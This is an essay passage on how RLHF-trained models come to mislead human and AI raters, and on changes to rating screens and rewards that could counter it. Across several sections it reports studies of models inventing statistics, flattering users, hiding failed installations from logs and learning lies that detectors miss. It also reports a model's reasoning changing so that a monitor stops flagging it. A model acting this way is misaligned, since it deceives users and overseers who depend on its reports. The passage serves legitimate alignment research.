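| Suppressed error | Nothing | The error message | No |
| Targeted flattery | Whether encouragement is good advice | Perhaps knowledge of the risks | Yes, with simulated users |
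| Well-presented correct answer (control) | Nothing | Nothing | No |

Targeted flattery fits this account best. The chatbot learned to encourage only the simulated users who rewarded encouragement, although the researchers had designed those users to have that weakness.

The program fitted to simple tests clearly meets the third condition, because Wen and colleagues designed the reward to imitate how their raters tested programs. In the pilot study, raters avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. This may be a bias, if they took passing a few easy tests as strong evidence. But raters also need to know the right result for any input they use, and for complicated inputs that can be difficult to work out by hand. The unreadable program probably fails the third condition, since its reward didn't depend on whether anyone could read it.

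In the three cases marked "perhaps", we don't know what unbiased raters would have done under the same time limit. Researchers could get closer to an answer by letting some raters take as long as they liked. If most of them rejected the invented statistics, the main problem was lack of time. If they looked nothing up and still approved the statistics, the problem was probably bias.

The account doesn't cover the suppressed error. In Lang and co-authors' theory, the rater draws a reasonable conclusion from an incomplete log, so the agent misleads her without exploiting any weakness. Rudinow's full definition would count this as deception, if we again replace intention with Pepp's condition. But that definition has two unlike parts, and one objection in the encyclopedia is that joining them with "or" doesn't explain what they have in common. Klenk adds the practical objection that developers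 would have to specify each time which kind of manipulation they were trying to prevent.

### Good teaching uses psychology too

A good teacher puts the main point first, uses vivid examples and returns to an idea before the class has forgotten it. These methods rely on how attention and memory work. If the exploitation account counted them as manipulation for that reason, it would be as broad as the versions of the bypassing account that count dressing up for a date.

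The reply is that a psychological regularity isn't always a weakness. Klenk mentions testimony, which people often accept without conscious reasoning if the speaker seems reliable. Most of what anyone knows about history depends on accepting testimony like this, and informing people this way isn't normally manipulation. Similarly, a numbered list makes use of readers' limited memory, but to help them follow the steps.

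The control case passes the test because the rater approves after following sound working, and a rater without any weakness would approve too. The case is harder if a correct answer is too difficult for the rater to check and she approves it because it sounds confident. An unbiased rater would have said she was unsure. This meets the first two conditions, and also the third if training made the model sound confident because confidence wins approval. On this account, the correct answer is then manipulative. I think this is right, because the same tone would have persuaded her of a wrong answer.

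Researchers could also test whether a style of presentation informs raters or just persuades them. A layout that makes reasoning easier to follow should help raters reject wrong answers as well as approve right ones. If it raises approval of correct answers from 70 to 80 per cent and lowers approval of wrong ones from 40 to 30, it is helping raters judge. A layout that raises approval of both by ten points is only making answers more attractive.

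Every answer must have some tone, length and order, so a developer can't avoid influencing raters, but it doesn't follow that training should favour whichever tone best gets wrong answers approved. Defenders of nudges similarly argue that influence is unavoidable, and the encyclopedia answers them with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

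### Can a model manipulate an AI rater?

AI raters have weaknesses that training can exploit. Wang's raters approved wrong sums, and some of Wu's raters accepted a false claim about which answer they had chosen. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI raters responded to an answer's length or position instead of its quality. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also favoured options in certain positions in a list.

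An AI rater can therefore meet the first two conditions of the test. The evidence is clearer than for people, because researchers can give the same rater two answers that differ only in a hedge. Whether a bias meets the third condition depends on what happens in training, which Fein and colleagues did not study. Wang's results come closer to showing that a bias meets it, because the false positive rate rose as the models trained against their raters.

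The other accounts are harder to apply. The bypassing account requires a rater whose reasoning can be bypassed or damaged. An AI rater does something that at least resembles reasoning if it compares a solution with the problem, writes out its thoughts and changes its verdict when it finds an error. A reward model that turns a text into a single number is much less likely to be reasoning. The covertness account requires a rater capable of awareness, because the influence has to escape that awareness. Those who attribute beliefs according to the role a state plays, as Berger does, can accept that AI raters have limited forms of reasoning and awareness. Those who find no good evidence of intentionality in language models will probably accept neither.

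The exploitation account avoids this dispute, but perhaps too easily. Someone who uses a metal disc of the right size and weight in place of a coin exploits a weakness in a vending machine, and spammers exploit weaknesses in filters. People say that the machine has been fooled or cheated, but few would call this manipulation in the sense that matters between people. Cohen's metaphor suggests why. To manipulate a person is to operate her as if she were a mechanism, and there is nothing objectionable about treating an actual mechanism that way.

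A measured bias shows that a model can exploit an AI rater, but not that it can manipulate one in the full sense. That would also require the rater to have reasoning of its own that deserves respect, which is an open question. The people who rely on the rater's verdicts do have such reasoning, and they may be misled. A developer who sees the scores rise may believe that the model has improved, and a user may trust the model for the same reason. Wen and colleagues warn that developers may not discover the problem by reading a few answers themselves, because the answers can mislead them too.

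### How developers define manipulation

Anthropic tells Claude, in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. These rules combine the exploitation and bypassing accounts, and use concealment as a warning sign instead of part of the definition of manipulation.

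In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI instead told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It listed psychological manipulation as one way of doing so, along with concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints. A separate rule prohibited sycophancy. The list covers selective quotation and suppressed errors whether or not they exploit a weakness in the user, but only if the model has an agenda, and it is unclear whether a tendency to win approval counts as one.

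Both companies wrote these rules mainly with users in mind, but the model also influences raters' judgement. Raters may even help decide whether an answer follows the rules. If a rater mistakes warm encouragement for good advice, she will probably judge that a flattering answer complies, and training will then reinforce the behaviour the rule was meant to prevent.

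## How should the rater's task and screen change?

A rule against flattery or invented evidence helps little if the rater can't recognise either. But developers also decide what she sees, how long she has and what she must do before giving a verdict, and each account of manipulation supports different changes to these conditions.

We can apply these changes to the case in which Wen and co-authors' model used invented statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals. The rater had three minutes, and her screen showed the passage, the question, two possible answers and the model's argument.

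### More time and a written reason

On the bypassing account, this screen gives the rater too little chance to reason. Developers could give her twenty minutes and have her write down a reason before she gives her verdict. In their position paper *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue for adding friction to chatbots too, because they think smooth conversation makes deception hard to notice. The paper doesn't include an experiment.

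Twenty minutes would be long enough to discover that the figures aren't in the passage, but she might not look. She cited the statistics when she explained her verdict, and would probably have written the same thing if the screen had asked for a reason earlier. It would be better to ask her for the sentence in the passage that settles the question and accept only text that appears there, because she would then have to open the passage.

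Slower judgement isn't always better. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 4.7 minutes to score work against a detailed rubric and 1.9 minutes to make a comparison, yet the comparisons matched the intended order of quality more closely. The two methods differ in more than speed, so this doesn't show how extra time would affect either one. More worryingly, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that people who researched a language model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. They had seen the answers first and may have looked mainly for evidence to support them.

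That is a reason to show the rater the question and the passage first, and the model's argument only after she has chosen an answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which deciding first made people rely less on AI advice. But answering first doesn't guarantee this. In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, 192 people answered difficult questions and then discussed each one with a chatbot, spending about seven minutes per question in total. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. The probability they gave to its answer still rose from about 53 to 81 per cent. Their final answers were 71 per cent correct, while the chatbot alone would have scored 75. Telling some of them about a bonus for questioning it well made no significant difference.

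### Disclosure, labels and training

On the covertness account, the remedy is to make the influence visible. The journals screen could show a banner stating that developers rewarded this model for winning approval, and a label beside the statistics naming the tactic.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested labels of this kind in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer people towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a tag on every reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could click on a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, how it might be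 working on them and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

People moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without the labels, and 3.3 points with them. That is a large effect for a change to a screen, but the chatbot was manipulative in every conversation, so a participant who stopped believing anything it wrote would have done as well as one who used the labels to tell good advice from bad. Smith and colleagues also didn't test the parts of the new screen separately, so the opening notice alone might account for most of the effect.

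The labels would be hard to reproduce for an ordinary model. This chatbot had instructions to plan each reply by picking a tactic and a hidden aim, and the interface took its labels from the plan. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers matched the human annotators' barely more often than chance. The two annotators agreed only moderately themselves. A model that learned through RLHF to invent statistics may have no such plan. The label on the journals screen might then be only "uses statistics", which is equally true of an honest answer.

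Developers could also train the raters. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had some participants act as a language model in a tutorial lasting about 15 minutes. They predicted the next word, imitated good answers, and then chose between two answers to earn a reward, as in RLHF. They also learned how a model can come to use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to charity, one tried to get money from them for no cause, and one recommended hotels while promoting some over others. No real money changed hands.

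The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent, though the evidence is thin (p = 0.045). If a chatbot persuaded half of the people who had watched the video, for example, it would persuade about 37 per cent of those who had done the tutorial. It isn't clear that the tutorial also made people better judges. Persuasion fell for the charity as well as for the swindler, and people who had done the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as *more* truthful, although it was quietly favouring certain hotels.

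That difference matters for ratings because a rater who becomes equally suspicious of correct and wrong answers can make as many mistakes as before. Suppose she approves 65 of 100 wrong answers and 80 of 100 correct ones, and a warning lowers both numbers by 15. She now wrongly approves 50 answers instead of 65 and wrongly rejects 35 instead of 20, so she still makes 85 mistakes. If she compares pairs of answers, a warning that lowers her opinion of both equally doesn't change which one she prefers, and the reward model learns the same thing as it would without the warning. Suspicion can also do harm. In Lang and co-authors' graphics-driver example, it led the agent to attempt an installation that would probably fail.

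A warning can also fully meet the covertness account's standard without removing the bias. Smith and colleagues' labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but their intention to follow its advice by only 0.52. The researchers also cite earlier disclosure studies in which people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

### Plain text and a quotation checker

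On the exploitation account, developers should either remove whatever triggers the bias or help with the check that the rater skips.

To remove the trigger, an AI model could rewrite every answer in the same neutral tone and layout, at a similar length. On the journals screen, this would remove the confident tone but leave the statistics, which are part of the argument. If the rewriting removed figures too, honest answers would lose their evidence.

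Rewriting can also remove honest signals. If a model writes that it isn't sure because the question is hard, the rater ought to know. Length can be informative too. By one estimate from Yang and colleagues, about 66 per cent of the advantage that the lawyers' comparisons had over chance was associated with length. Part of that may be bias, but they point out that good legal work covers edge cases and details, which takes space. Narwane and colleagues make the more general point that the cues that make a chatbot helpful can also deceive.

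A developer could take the model's confidence out of the prose and show it as a number in a fixed place, though numbers also sway people. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, raters relied too heavily on an AI's judgement when its confidence appeared beside it, even though the scores were fairly accurate.

Helping raters with the check they skip seems more promising. To catch invented quotations, a program only has to search the passage for each quotation. On the journals screen, it would show "not found" beside every made-up figure that the argument presents as a quotation, and the rater could confirm this in seconds. The corrected training run in the re-examination of Wen and co-authors' study used similar marks.

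The same tool would mark the Belphin quotations as genuine, which might make that wrong answer more convincing. Each mark should therefore link to the paragraph surrounding the quotation. For programs, the equivalent would be a set of difficult test inputs with known correct results. Flattery has no obvious equivalent, though developers could at least ask users separately whether they liked a reply and whether it was good advice.

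*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general tool. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each question into smaller ones and left the ones it was unsure about to the person. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions from QuALITY, the source of Wen and co-authors' reading task, though the researchers tried it on at most 30 of these questions. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers suspect this was because the smaller questions were about what was said in a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

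### Full sources and added context

Giving the rater the whole source and no time limit would directly bring her closer to the outcome account's semi-ideal conditions, but it is too slow for most ratings. Tarsney estimates that testing a single model's effect on people this way would take thousands of hours of work.

Tarsney therefore proposes "defensive systems", AI models that detect misleading statements and add context to them. Below the argument about journals, such a system might note that the passage contains none of these figures and link to the paragraphs about funding. Developers could train it by rewarding notes that bring readers' beliefs close to the beliefs people reach after long study. Or they could have people investigate a statement before scoring the notes on it. Both methods are expensive, but developers would need to use them only once for each generation of models. The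 reward would depend on careful verdicts instead of three-minute ones, so notes that merely sound convincing would earn less of it.

Tarsney finds it less objectionable to attach notes to all AI-generated text than to attach them only to text that a government or company dislikes. Putting notes on every answer also helps raters, because if only suspicious answers had notes, the presence of a note would reveal the system's verdict.

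Tarsney also recommends "extreme transparency", which means that AI-generated text would come with the name of the exact model, the prompt, and the full unedited output. The full output would help most with the suppressed error, if it included the log from before the agent discarded anything. But naming the model would undo blind rating, which keeps a rater's opinion of a model from affecting her verdict on its answer. Developers could show her the prompt and the log before she rates the answer, and the model's name afterwards.

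### Critics and debaters

Researchers have already tested simpler systems similar to defensive systems. Tarsney reports that Saunders and co-authors showed in 2022 that language models can write useful critiques of summaries and find flaws in summaries that people had deliberately made misleading. CriticGPT, a later system for finding errors in AI output, did better than individual people. But according to Jain and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

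A critic may be wrong, and no one rebuts its criticism. In a debate, by contrast, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. On the journals screen, the opposing debater would have a strong reason to point out that the figures aren't in the passage.

Khan and co-authors tested debate in 2024 with debaters who could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judges, and it helped more when the researchers selected persuasive debaters. When a single model argued for one answer, the judges became less accurate as the model got stronger, because they agreed with it more often. A rater who reads one argument is in much the same position as those judges. In other experiments that year, debate had no consistent advantage when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

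In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people without any hidden text. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single copy argued for one answer and took questions from the judge, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate judges started lower, since about half of all participants began with a mistaken view of the topic, and they finished not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy was higher when votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. It did not improve further when the judges discussed the case with each other after the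 debate.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In the simplest version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that, after debates about disputed factual claims, AI judges with human-like personas were correct up to 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for people.

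Reading arguments for both answers may mainly protect a rater from being misled. Some of the people in Recchia and colleagues' study read a chatbot's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. They moved less towards the chatbot's own answer than the others and did better when it was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

### When the assistant is wrong

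Critics, debaters and defensive systems are AI models, so they may sway the rater too. The best evidence for this objection comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. In one version, the screen listed up to three answers suggested by Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. In another, Gemini broke the question into steps and filled in the ones it was confident about.

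The majority verdict of three raters was right 62.5 per cent of the time without help, 61.7 per cent with the suggested answers and 64.5 per cent with the steps. The overall changes were small because much larger changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Where Sonnet was wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The table compares this with two other experiments. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. Jain and colleagues had raters check sentences from Gemini's answers with the help of an AI fact-checker, again where the AI was unsure.

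| Experiment | Help on the screen | Change in accuracy where the AI was right (points) | Change where it was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Up to three suggested answers | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | Question broken into steps | +11.5 | −14.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Two suggested answers | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Jain and colleagues | Evidence, reasoning and the AI's judgement | About +15 | Significantly lower |
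| Jain and colleagues | Search results and evidence only | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |

The last column matters most for training. If the assistant leads a rater to accept the same wrong answers that the model tends to give, training will reinforce those answers.

Shi and colleagues had tried to prevent this by putting the suggested answers in random order and hiding how confident Sonnet was. Yet when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 16 per cent on another. Picking at random would have worked better. Raters couldn't see which answer was the favourite, so its reasons must have been more convincing. The researchers describe their comparisons as observational. On some factual questions, the assistants also lacked the web search that the models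 they were compared with had used, so part of the harm may come from unusually poor advice.

The table's last row answers the objection. Jain and colleagues compared ten screens, with about 72 raters for each. The only one that significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent, showed search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or judgement. Raters who saw the reasoning and judgement as well did better still when the AI was right, but they also accepted its mistakes, despite warnings in several places on the screen. It seems best for an assistant to find material that the rater can check, without giving its verdict. The "not found" mark on the journals screen and a link to the paragraphs on funding both do this, but a note calling the argument misleading gives a verdict. Developers should therefore probably adopt the context from Tarsney's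 defensive systems and leave out the assessment.

This doesn't remove the danger, because an assistant can also mislead by choosing which true evidence to show. If developers rewarded it for convincing raters, it would probably learn to do that. They would do better to reward it for how accurate raters become on questions with known answers, and to test it separately on questions where its own answer is wrong.

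### The journals screen, rebuilt

The order in which things appear matters, since each piece of help can bias what the rater does next. A screen that follows the evidence so far might work like this:

1. The rater sees the question, the two options and the passage, without the model's argument. She chooses an option and records her confidence.
2. The argument appears in its original wording. A mark beside each quotation shows whether it is in the passage, with a link to the paragraph around it.
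3. An argument for the other option appears, with its quotations marked in the same way.
4. She copies the sentence from the passage that best supports her verdict, and then gives it. "I can't tell" is one of the choices.

The screen has no time limit, or a generous one. It has no banner and no label naming a tactic, since a general warning lowers trust in good and bad answers alike. The answer keeps its original style, because rewriting it might remove an honest expression of doubt. When Smith and colleagues tested an early design on 12 people, a permanent panel listing every tactic overwhelmed them and they rarely used it, which also suggests showing raters little at once.

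A rater who saw "not found" beside one statistic after another would very probably reject the answer. The paragraph links should help the rater check the Belphin quotations, and the opposing argument should help them spot the fallacy about "green" journals. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and the opposing argument may give raters more to read without making their ratings much more accurate.

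Developers should also change how they pay for verdicts, since Wen and co-authors' scheme for programmers rewarded overconfidence. On questions with known answers, they could instead pay

$9 × (1 − (c − t)²)

where c is the rater's stated probability that the answer is correct, and t is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A programmer with an even chance of being right would then earn $4.50 on average by claiming certainty and $6.75 by answering 50 per cent, so honest doubt would pay better.

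Any version of the screen will soon need revising. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. By then, the evidence that had once helped them made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, judgement and confidence made them less accurate. The model changes too, because training leads it to give more of the wrong answers that raters still approve on the new screen.

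## How should the reward change?

As long as raters' approval is the reward, training will reinforce answers that raters approve by mistake, however good the screen is. Developers can also change the reward, but the accounts of manipulation differ on what most needs changing.

### Paying for correct answers

The most direct change is to reward the model for being right. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program rewards those whose final answer matches a reference solution. Depending on the task, the checks in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) look for the exact answer, recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, run a program against test cases, or have a small language model compare the answer with the reference. The researchers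 withhold the reasoning behind the answer from this small model, in case it biases the comparison.

A judge that never reads an argument can't be swayed by it, so this change helps under every account. It fits the indifference account's first condition most closely, because the model no longer has the function of persuading anyone. It also helps under Pepp's condition, because invented statistics can't spread through their persuasiveness if the model isn't rewarded for persuading people. This is consistent with Wen and co-authors' control run, where the false positive rate rose much less than in the other runs.

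This would work for the question about open-access journals, since readers with no time limit had already settled the answer, but not for advice on a quarrel with a friend, which has no reference answer. Even when the answer can be checked, a model that picks the right option and supports it with an invented quotation earns the full reward, because the check covers only the choice of option.

Rewarding only correct answers can also make solutions harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. On the bypassing account this is a change for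 the worse, because a solution that nobody can follow gives a rater nothing to reason about.

### Sources for the reward model

When developers do need raters' judgement, they should make sure the reward model can check what it scores. In the corrected run described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, most of the gain in accuracy came from access to the full story.

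The same remedy suits the suppressed error. In Lang and co-authors' graphics-driver example, hiding failed installations increased the agent's reward only because the rater couldn't see the failures. With the complete log, an agent that hid them would earn 3 on average, less than the 3.5 for showing them. The covertness account recommends this remedy because it leaves nothing out of the record. But the raters, and not only the reward model, need the complete log, because a reward model trained on their ratings of the shortened log will learn their mistaken estimates.

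Full information doesn't always prevent the problem either, as Kenton and co-authors' mathematics runs showed.

### Correcting for agreement, length and style

On the exploitation account, developers should remove the bias from the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. It applies when a user has stated a false belief:

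corrected reward = reward − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is just large enough to cancel the advantage of agreeing. In the earlier example, λ would be about 0.41, and the model would still agree in 20 per cent of its answers no matter how strongly training favoured reward.

The correction only keeps sycophancy from growing, so the original 20 per cent remains. Shapira and colleagues did not test it in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. Developers would also need to know when the user is wrong and to detect agreement reliably, which can be as subtle as a choice of emphasis.

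Other researchers change the reward model instead. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features of an answer that should affect its score from those that shouldn't, and the resulting scores hardly vary with length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) suppresses cues such as length and exclamation marks during scoring. This made the reward model more accurate on pairs where the better answer had fewer of these cues, without reducing its overall accuracy.

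The bias towards agreeing with users seems harder to remove. Fein and colleagues tried to erase the internal signal that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing. On one set of questions, one reward model then favoured a user's wrong suggestion 16 per cent of the time, down from 36.5 per cent. But on school mathematics, another reward model did so more often, up from about 76 to 89 per cent.

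Most of these results come from scoring existing answers. Training is a harder test, because the model can respond to the correction by writing different answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model and subtracted a penalty for length from its reward. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused both changes.

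A likely explanation is that hedges make answers longer. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a model penalized for length can raise its reward by leaving hedges out. If human raters also trust a confident tone, correcting for length would make the model exploit that bias more.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts the pressure to another bias. This is true even if the testers know the real quality of every answer, because the difference lies in what the model writes after training. They surveyed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend training a model on the corrected reward, or at least using the reward to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

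An unbiased reward model can still spread a bias. Hahm and colleagues selected answers using independent reward models with no preference for the word "AI", but the word still became more common because the better answers contained it. The existing remedies they tried either didn't fully solve the problem or made the answers worse.

### Waiting for the consequences

People usually rate advice before they know how it will turn out, so a model can earn a good rating by raising false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, and a language model then simulates what happens next. For instance, a user who bought a television might discover that it lacks the 8K screen they needed. The rater judges the conversation only after this simulation. The simulation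 doesn't depend on what the assistant promised, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

The raters in training were language models, but Liang and colleagues tested the trained assistants on 200 people in a simulated shop. Each person needed a product with a particular feature, questioned the assistant, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant immediately and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest.

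| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (%) | 64 | 23 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have missed the difference. The effect also carried over to other tasks. On a public test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, ordinary RLHF in the shop raised the score from 0.685 to 0.700, while hindsight simulation lowered it to 0.667.

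Hindsight suits the outcome account because it gives the rater some of the information she would have under semi-ideal conditions. It could also expose a suppressed error. For example, someone who later tries to run a calculation on the graphics card will discover that CUDA isn't installed.

But hindsight helps only if the outcome reveals the fault. In the test with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they wouldn't have noticed if the assistant had talked them out of a suitable product. How far ahead the rater looks also matters. Williams and co-authors' simulated users enjoyed their first cigarette and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Hindsight after one afternoon would reinforce that advice, and it would probably be corrected only if the rater could see the effects decades later.

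### Auditing a share of the ratings

When the consequences are slow or hard to simulate, developers can use careful review instead. Reviewers with full sources and no time limit could re-examine a random share of the ratings, and developers could penalize the model for every approval the reviewers overturn. This also suits the outcome account and takes much less work than reviewing every rating.

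**Illustration, with invented numbers.** Suppose a model can give either a convincing wrong answer or a plain honest one. Raters approve the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time, and careful review would overturn 60 of those 70 points. They approve the honest answer 50 per cent of the time, and review would overturn 5 points. Each approval earns 1, developers audit a share q of the ratings, and each overturned approval costs k. The average rewards are:

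convincing wrong answer: 0.70 − 0.60 × q × k

plain honest answer: 0.50 − 0.05 × q × k

The honest answer earns more than the wrong one when 0.55 × q × k is greater than 0.20, so q × k must be greater than about 0.36. If an overturned approval only loses the credit it had earned (k = 1), developers have to audit about 37 per cent of ratings. If it loses twice that credit (k = 2), auditing 19 per cent is enough, and the wrong answer then earns 0.472 and the honest one 0.481.

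Above all, this assumes that the reviewers are not fooled too. If they overturned only 30 points of the wrong answer's approvals instead of 60, q × k would have to exceed 0.8, so at k = 2 developers would need to audit more than 40 per cent of ratings. If they overturned only 5 points, both answers would lose the same amount and no amount of auditing would help. Raising k doesn't solve this, and it increases the penalty whenever reviewers mistakenly overturn an approval of an honest answer.

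The illustration also assumes that the model can't tell which ratings developers will audit. If reviewers checked only conversations with a recognisable kind of user, the model could learn to be honest with those users alone, just as the therapy chatbots learned to treat susceptible users differently. Finally, the illustration treats the 60 points as fixed, although training could teach the model to give wrong answers that reviewers are less likely to catch.

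### Training against a detector

An automatic detector could easily check every answer, but subtracting a penalty whenever it finds manipulation would discourage only the kinds it can detect. Suppose it flags invented quotations in arguments about journals. An argument that wins approval with a misleading choice of real quotations keeps its full reward, so training makes that kind of argument more common. On the covertness account, this could make matters worse, because the reward now favours influence that is harder to notice.

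*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether this happens. Cundy and Gleave built 65,000 examples in which an assistant knows certain facts and can answer a question truthfully or with a lie. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The detector was a probe that read a language model's internal activations. Cundy and Gleave used it when labelling the training data, and they scored the answers with a formula instead of human raters. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1.

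When the detector caught fewer than about 75 per cent of the lies in the data, models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers. If the detector caught 70 per cent of lies whatever the model wrote, lying would earn −0.1 on average (0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1), much less than telling the truth would. But the models had learned to write the kinds of lie that the detector missed. An audit could fail in the same way, because reviewers can catch a smaller share of wrong answers as the model changes.

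This result wasn't inevitable. Three things kept the models mostly honest:

- **A better detector.** With one that caught 95 per cent of lies, a trained model lied in about 8 per cent of its answers.
- **A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model.** With a detector that caught about 70 per cent, lying fell towards zero as this penalty increased.
- **Less exploration.** Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers, instead of trying out their own, lied less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic detection rates.

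The experiment used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The lies in it directly contradicted facts the model had been given, which makes them easier to define than selective quotation or flattery. A good detector may not be available for unintended sophistry, since Wen and co-authors' probe failed on the misleading programs in their study.

Some evidence comes from other settings. Cundy and Gleave cite an experiment in which Bowen Baker and co-authors penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to exploit the reward. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Similarly, Williams and co-authors' booking chatbot switched from lying to subtler steering when an AI judge filtered its training data.

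Cundy and Gleave recommend additional monitoring that isn't used in labelling, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. Developers would benefit from reserving their best detector for this monitoring, because if they train against it, a low rate of detected manipulation may mean only that the model has learned to avoid detection.

### Rewarding answers that reveal reasons

These changes are not enough on the indifference account, because audits and detectors penalize only some bad reasons, and a reward for correctness ignores reasons altogether. For Klenk, the goal of revealing reasons has to help explain why the model argues as it does. The reward should therefore depend on whether the argument shows the rater *why* the answer is right, as well as on whether the answer is right.

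Kirchner and colleagues' main experiment comes close to this. In what they call prover-verifier training, a large model, the prover, writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

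The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions in its next round. If a confident tone makes wrong solutions convincing, the verifier learns to stop relying on that tone, and the helpful prover gains less by using it. The helpful prover can still convince the verifier with features of correct solutions that wrong ones can't easily copy, such as steps that a weaker reader can check. This resembles the earlier test for whether a layout informs raters or just persuades them.

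The effect carried over to people, although no people took part in the training. Given 45 seconds for each solution, they judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct.

But fewer answers were correct than when training rewarded only correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and people seemed to catch fewer of them, though that finding comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. Because a single model plays both roles, this training also makes it better at deceiving people when asked to.

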